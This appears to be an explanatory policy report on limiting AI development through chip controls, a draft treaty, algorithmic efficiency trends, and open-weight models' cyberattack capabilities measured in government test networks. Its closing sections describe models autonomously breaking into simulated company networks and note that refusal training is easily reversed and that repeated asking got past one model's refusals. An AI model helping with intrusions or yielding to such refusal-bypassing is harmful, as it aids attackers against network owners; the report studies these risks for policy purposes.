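A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant, according to BIS (2026), to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing limits on chip exports. Anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s, roughly one-fiftieth the size of Tencent's deal.

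Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips. The United States doesn't own most of the foreign data centres it wants to restrict, so it threatens to withhold new chips from them. The rule against renting therefore depends on controlling the supply of new chips, as the rule against selling does.

Enforcement also depends on whether the government acts. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier worldwide rule, and did not replace it until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told legitimate operators that they could keep using chips they already had. Even the new rule exempts systems that online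 retailers and social media companies use.

### Rewards and closed markets

MIRI would rather attract countries to its proposed coalition than punish them. Members could use one another's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would pay part of poorer members' monitoring costs. A large stock of chips is most useful for this approach, because a coalition with more chips has more spare compute to share.

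Outsiders would lose access to markets as well as chips. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies could not gain customers by moving somewhere with looser rules. The ban's effect would depend on how many customers the coalition has, not on its share of compute. Neither the reward nor the ban is likely to persuade a government that expects to gain far more from superintelligence than from trade.

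A government may also turn down a reward that makes it dependent on the giver. When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. IFP expects China to keep steering buyers towards domestic chips whatever the United States decides.

### Restricting research

Limits on chips lose their effect if researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The treaty would therefore ban research into better AI chips, more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, and ways to train outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the treaty last.

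They think enforcing a ban on certain AI research is feasible because few people do this work. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom hundreds may be critical, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would also prohibit their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere in the world.

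Enforcement here relies entirely on laws, police and borders, not on compute. The number of people to watch would grow if the knowledge spread. By the same paper's estimate, tens of millions of people may already have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

### The case for partial membership

A treaty that binds only its members could leave the most reckless developers free to continue. MIRI replies that a coalition does not need every country. If it included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders would be unable to make modern AI chips, buy them or secretly rent them from members. Researchers who moved abroad to help a banned project would risk arrest. Any project that started anyway would have to rely on ageing chips while several intelligence services looked for it.

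This argument is strong for a country with few chips and no chip industry, but it depends heavily on China's membership, since China has both chips and a chip industry. It also depends on active enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped their own development without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up with today's leaders in a couple of years.

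MIRI admits that, in the extreme case, countries outside the treaty could improve their algorithms enough to cancel out the coalition's lead in compute, but it expects this to take a country with little compute many years. Officials could respond by lowering the treaty's thresholds, and in an emergency they could do so immediately for 30 days. But they would then have to search for ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

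### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If a project ignored the treaty, treaty members would take what the draft calls protective actions. MIRI lists these in order of increasing severity: imposing sanctions, interfering through cyber operations, and seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware. The treaty would apply the same sequence to members and non-members.

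MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as precedents. Much of the world imposed crippling sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons, and other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But North Korea still has its weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. The treaty they propose would have to meet a higher standard, because they believe a single failure could kill everyone.

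*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project through sabotage before it succeeded, and that this prospect would deter each state from trying. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

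This kind of deterrence requires intelligence about the other side's projects, the means to damage them and the willingness to risk retaliation. A compute majority provides none of these, and a state with few AI chips but capable spies and missiles could threaten the compute leader. The leader may be more exposed, because its large data centres are hard to hide, while a small project is harder to find.

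A state relying on deterrence must also be able to tell when to strike. If it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary data centre, and if it waits too long, the project may already have succeeded. Even a well-timed attack on a nuclear power might be too dangerous. MIRI adds that members may leave the treaty and join the race if they doubt they can stop a forbidden project.

### Chips that carry their own rules

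In a proof-of-work blockchain, everyone's software applies the same rule to settle which record counts, so enforcement doesn't need inspectors or sabotage. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed building something similar into AI chips, which they called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would come with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can block it. An enclosure around both would disable the chip if someone tried to tamper with it.

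The guarantees are flexible because their designers can change the rules after the chips leave the factory. Suppose the United States and China each hold a secret key, and every chip accepts a new rule only if both have signed it. If they sign a rule that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence, chips in a third country will stop when an unlicensed run reaches that limit, even if neither government owns the chips or knows what they are computing.

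Whoever held the keys would control such chips. A coalition that controlled how manufacturers made the chips could set the rules for all of them, even if it owned very few.

So far the full system exists only as a design. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure mechanisms of this kind, and expected development to take another two to five years. That estimate is for protection against states that would try to break the mechanism but fear getting caught. An adversary that didn't care about getting caught would be harder to stop. Current chips probably have weaknesses that would let their owners bypass monitoring, and an owner could also decline to install an update.

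Chips made without the mechanism would need other controls. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add safeguards to existing chips in one to two years, but only if governments already knew where the chips were. Until the safeguards were added, inspectors would have to watch the chips or owners would have to switch them off. A country with its own factories could also keep making chips without the second processor.

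Unlike a rule-breaking miner's blocks, models trained on chips without the guarantee would keep their value, and those chips might sell for more than chips with it. The rule would therefore apply only to the share of the world's compute that the coalition could bring under it by controlling manufacturing, by inspection or by force.

### Who holds the switch

Controls strong enough to stop a determined state could also serve a dictator. The treaty would concentrate chips in known places, give officials access to training runs and keep track of researchers. It also allows for mechanisms to disable chips remotely, which its council, at first only the United States and China, could use if it could not verify how the chips were being used. This ability would give whoever controlled it more power as economies came to depend more on AI.

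Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison is persuasive only to someone who shares their view that superintelligence is close. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting surveillance to prevent a danger that might be decades away.

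They propose to limit the danger through shared control between states, narrow legal powers and transparency. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and inspectors could not take data out of a training facility. Petrie and colleagues add technical safeguards. Anyone could inspect their design for hidden functions, and the second processor could confirm, without revealing the owner's data, that a chip had followed a rule.

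Requiring signatures from both Washington and Beijing would keep either government from changing the rules alone. But it would not protect a third country if the two agreed to switch off its chips.

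## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A ceiling on training compute keeps a capability out of reach only while that capability takes more compute than the ceiling allows, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one divided by the training compute needed for a given level of capability. If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 10²³ FLOP now, efficiency has risen tenfold.

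Much of the efficiency gain probably comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word for it. Anson Ho argues this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other AI models.

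Distillation can reduce the compute needed even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. Someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation suits an outsider who is behind a coalition and has access to its models' outputs.

### How researchers estimate it

The simplest method is to choose a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that amount fell. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

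The estimated fall in compute depends heavily on which capability level is chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Later methods look only slightly better if the level is easy, because an early method could have reached it with a little more compute. They look like an enormous advance if the level is so hard that an early method might have needed practically unlimited compute to reach it.

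Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They started from a known formula for the error a language model makes when it predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters in the model, and *D* the amount of text it trains on. *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become, and the other letters are constants. A better method gives the same error with a smaller model and less text. To model this, the researchers multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with time, and chose the growth rates that best fitted language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, which means it fell nearly threefold each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

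This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions or reason through a problem. It also rests on the false assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

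### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to halt AI development. The low figure is the 2024 estimate. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), also from MIRI, by Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty.

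Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve from better methods alone. Catch-up may be faster, because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that the goal is achievable. It is also the more relevant rate for a minority trying to acquire capabilities that a coalition already has.

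He compared models from 2023 to 2025 using an index that averages their scores on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each of a series of scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The lines showed the compute needed falling by anywhere from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted more came to 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

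A critic of the full post objected that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and that a few models trained with wasteful amounts of compute were responsible for them. Scher removed two of the suspected models and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic accepted this, but added that newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and that models which reason at length shift some of the compute from training to running. The critic still expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher expected 20-fold.

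Two other estimates are lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also with Ho as first author, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how much compute better methods save. Scher objects that its main result depends on a relationship estimated from only 12 models, all from the Llama series. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate about 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

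| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho, personal judgement in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
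| Scher, median | 16-fold | not given |
| Scher, personal judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | not given |

The threefold estimate is probably too low for recent years because it leaves out post-training, and the sixtyfold estimate depends on one analyst's weights. A rate of around tenfold fits most of the recent evidence, but the ranges are so wide that twofold or fiftyfold would not be very surprising.

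Some of the agreement between sources is also weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that put the halving time at six to eight months, but one is the statistical estimate for pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the price of running models.

### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run, or smaller

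*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model good enough to reach a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Without those two effects, the price falls about threefold a year.

Other estimates vary widely with the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on another, AIME 2024. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token (a short piece of text) may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year at a fixed level of performance. The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses to reach its answer.

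A third trend is that the models reaching a given level of capability are getting smaller. Size determines what hardware can hold a model, and so whether someone can run it at home. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge than the company's GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two took about the same compute to train.

The compute needed to train a model can fall while the cost of using it rises. Scher compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models that came out about seven and a half months apart. The later one has 30 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performs better. But it costs more to use because it writes far more text to reach each answer.

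A ceiling on training runs depends on the first trend. A coalition that wanted to stop people from running an existing model would instead have to watch the price and the size.

### From a rate to a delay

Suppose a capability takes *R* times as much compute as a minority can put into one training run, and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the requirement is *R*/*g*^*t* times the minority's compute. The minority can train the model when this reaches 1, so *g*^*t* = *R*, and

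*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

For *R* = 100, the delay is 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2.0 years if *g* is 10, and 1.1 years if *g* is 60. The delay grows with the logarithm of *R*, so a coalition gains little time by adding to its lead. Each tenfold increase in *R* adds 2.1 years if *g* is 3, one year if *g* is 10, and less than seven months if *g* is 60.

The minority's own compute may grow too. If it grows by a factor *h* each year, the gap closes from both sides:

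*t* = ln(*R*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*h*))

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. A minority that replaced all its chips every year on a constant budget would therefore have *h* = 1.49. One that kept up with the world's total compute, which grew 2.6-fold in a year, would have *h* = 2.6.

| Minority's own compute | Delay at *g* = 3 | At *g* = 10 | At *g* = 60 |
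|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Grows 1.49-fold a year | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

Growth in the minority's compute shortens the delay most when efficiency improves slowly. Keeping up with the world's growth nearly halves the delay at *g* = 3, but saves less than three months at *g* = 60.

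These delays are for a fixed capability. The minority may take longer to reach newer capabilities, because the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the minority's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, *R* almost doubles from one year's leading models to the next. With *g* = 3, the minority would then take about four months longer to reach each year's new capabilities than it took to reach the previous year's, or a little over two months longer with *g* = 10.

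The calculation also treats *g* as the same for everyone and constant over time, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Do small developers get the same gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain, far less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual results. The total stayed below 100-fold even with published estimates for methods the team did not test.

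To test whether the gains grow with scale, the team then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level. If that trend continues to the amounts of compute common in 2023, the transformer's advantage reaches 352-fold.

Another 3.7-fold comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale. Smaller improvements contribute 2.6-fold. All these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

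On this account, large developers gained far more from new methods than small developers did. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, compared with 32-fold from better hardware. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the team's results as improvements of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. For *R* = 100 and constant compute, the delay would be 11 years at the first rate and 5 years at the second.

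The slower rate probably doesn't apply to the outsiders that a coalition would worry about. Sixteen H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored under MIRI's treaty, can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about a second. A country with thousands of chips works much closer to the frontier's scale than to the scale of these experiments, and it already uses transformers.

The experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the trend was extended across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent models. The experiments did not test better data or post-training. Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

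Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. For example, one common addition to the transformer makes it about twice as efficient at any scale. Successive models with this addition improve by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because developers keep training them with more compute, which increases the transformer's advantage. But they stay about twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so they show no progress against that baseline. A high rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee further gains over current models.

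A small developer may also miss out on methods that larger ones keep secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that secrecy could considerably slow developers with little compute, though they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress spreads. In the formula, *g* should include only the methods that reach the minority. If the leaders' methods improve tenfold a year and half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, stays secret, the minority's *g* is about 3.2, and its delay for *R* = 100 doubles from two years to four.

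### Would limits on compute slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a coalition might hope that limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates from the original papers how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

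Many algorithmic innovations needed very little computation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, trained all its models on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of computation, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. About half of the innovations would still have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more computation than GPT-2's training took, or more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

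That result covers only successes, since the papers rarely report failed experiments or the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model. The sample also leaves out post-training and anything the leading American companies have not published. But the result could err in the other direction, since researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

The computation used to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that took a significant amount. Barnett calculates that by 2028 a typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so limits at that level might begin to have an effect.

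Compute may matter more than Barnett's count suggests. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an invention whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a researcher with few chips may discard it. The leading companies act as if large experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments and other development work.

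Whitfill and colleagues take this view to its limit, with a model in which compute for experiments is the only thing holding back new methods. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *E* the compute that goes into experiments. Progress then follows

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The first factor allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and the second for more experiments producing more ideas. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency and the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's projection of its spending, which slows after 2028, the forecast date for AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month moves from 2029 to 2033. The forecast assumes that more or better researchers could not make up for a shortage of experiments.

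If a shortage of compute for experiments does slow progress, a coalition's own research affects how quickly outsiders catch up. A coalition that restricts others but keeps expanding its own data centres will keep discovering methods, and some will leak. If it also stopped its own experiments, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly for everyone. Barnett counted many ideas that came from small experiments, which suggests that this would not be enough, and he also recommends legal restrictions on research.

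### When AI does the research

AI models now do part of the work of finding better methods. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic put the figure at roughly 4 times in its report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these numbers, say that their size is hard to interpret but that they are clearly rising.

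If algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, every delay in the formula would halve, provided the new methods spread. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability fell a hundredfold each year instead of tenfold, a minority that needs 100 times its own compute would wait one year instead of two. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the growth rate, though, because they may still have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

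Progress could accelerate further if better AI produces better methods, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort, which is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year;
- how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
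- how much research effort increases when capability rises by one point on that index.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the third number would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at around 9% from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which makes the product about 0.6. They call this a rough calculation and note that the number has been rising. If the product is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the loop fades without more people or compute.

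The acceleration may also come in bursts, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the total would fall by almost half and then stop falling until someone improved the other step.

AI-assisted research takes compute, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. A coalition with most of the world's compute could do more of this research than anyone else, and would probably make most of the discoveries.

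## Have actors with little compute reached dangerous capabilities?

An actor with little compute can gain a dangerous capability by running a model that somebody else trained. This already happens in cyberattacks. Companies with much less compute than the leading American companies publish models that can break into small, weakly defended networks, and attackers are using cheap models that anyone can download. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker.

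### Training a model and running one

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. Running the model takes about two for each parameter and each token it reads or writes. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, and a job of *T* tokens, the ratio of training compute to running compute is

6*ND* / 2*NT* = 3*D*/*T*

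Training DeepSeek-V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens took some 440,000 times as much compute as running it on a long job of 100 million tokens would. This ratio does not depend on the model's size. On 16 H100s at full speed, the training would take six years and the job seven minutes. A real job would take longer, because a model generates one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data.

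The user also needs enough memory to hold the model. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, require nine H100s, which together cost about $280,000 at 2025 prices. Someone who can't afford that can rent the machines or wait for a smaller model. *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding by Epoch AI that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI of a year or less before.

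Renting access to AI models is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of the computation.

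GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access to the model. An outsider might also steal a closed model's parameters, or use distillation to train their own model more cheaply.

The leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies work under American export controls and have much less compute than their American rivals, but far more than a criminal group or a small state. Their models show what a developer with moderate compute can train. Once the parameters are public, people with hardly any compute can have the same capability.

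### How many months behind?

The capability lag is the time between when a model first reaches a capability and when actors with less compute gain access to that capability. Analysts estimate it by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first scored as high.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index.

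The estimated lag is longer for cyberattack. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry used a version of the same index that covers only cyber tests. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven months on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

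| Who measured it | When | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | about 3 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattack | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months is shorter than Barry's six to seven partly because Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Barry's estimate and before Raschka's. The model also did well at cyberattack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it comparable to a closed model that Anthropic released in June, which implies a lag of four to five months.

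Closed models have also improved unusually fast at cyberattacks. In April 2026, two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. Sudden advances by the leaders lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up.

Distillation may contribute as well. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was so far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up general skills more easily than skills that the other model's safeguards keep out of those answers.

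The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the lags for general ability may be too short if they rely heavily on public tests.

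A lag of a few months can make a large difference in what a model can do. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind would manage tasks only about 40% as long as the leader's. But an outsider who wants to break into a small company's network needs only a model capable of doing that, even if the leader's model is better.

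### The test networks

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI built weaknesses into this network, and nobody defends it.

According to AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber attack test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish.

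An open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, completed the range about three months later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot published the model's parameters. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports.

| Results published | Model | Open-weight? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No | Completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
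| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No | Also completed The Last Ones |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes, soon after the test | Completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every finished run |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, but did not complete the hardest one |

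The three months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 understate the lag, because Kimi K3 matched the leader once on an easy network but not on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also included 41 tasks in which models had to turn a software flaw into full control of a program. The Decoder reports that the leading American models succeeded in 20 of them, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none.

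Zero Energy is much closer to a well-run company's network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

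OpenAI's safeguards were off during these tests, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) nevertheless calls the results a rapid advance since April. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

No open-weight model had broken into Zero Energy by then. But since the summer, people had been able to download models that could attack a small, badly defended network from start to finish, a capability that had seemed exceptional in April.

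### What attackers have done

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed freely available attack software combined with either cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these programs was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

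The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used a closed model through a reseller. If many went through resellers, part of the rise comes from the leaders' own models, and restricting open-weight models would not stop that part.

The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers could now find a forgotten password or key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

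That assessment covers the attacks that victims and the NCSC noticed. The agency said current tools are easy to detect, but warned that future ones might not be. Attacks that are harder to detect would be less likely to appear in its evidence.

So far, actors with little compute have become able to do familiar kinds of harm on a larger scale. The amount of harm depends on total effort, so more chips still help the attacker. But a search for a forgotten key takes so little compute that an attacker with a small budget can run many of them.

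### What the developer chooses

How dangerous an open-weight model is also depends on what its developer teaches it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

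Moonshot's choice doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but reduced its gain over its predecessor by only about a sixth. Even without the material, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new ranges. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't remove most of the skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

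The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and ban users, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people have copies on their own machines. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. It says that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that try to trick it into complying, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users of open-weight models can often undo the developer's safeguards. AISI says people with access to the parameters can easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

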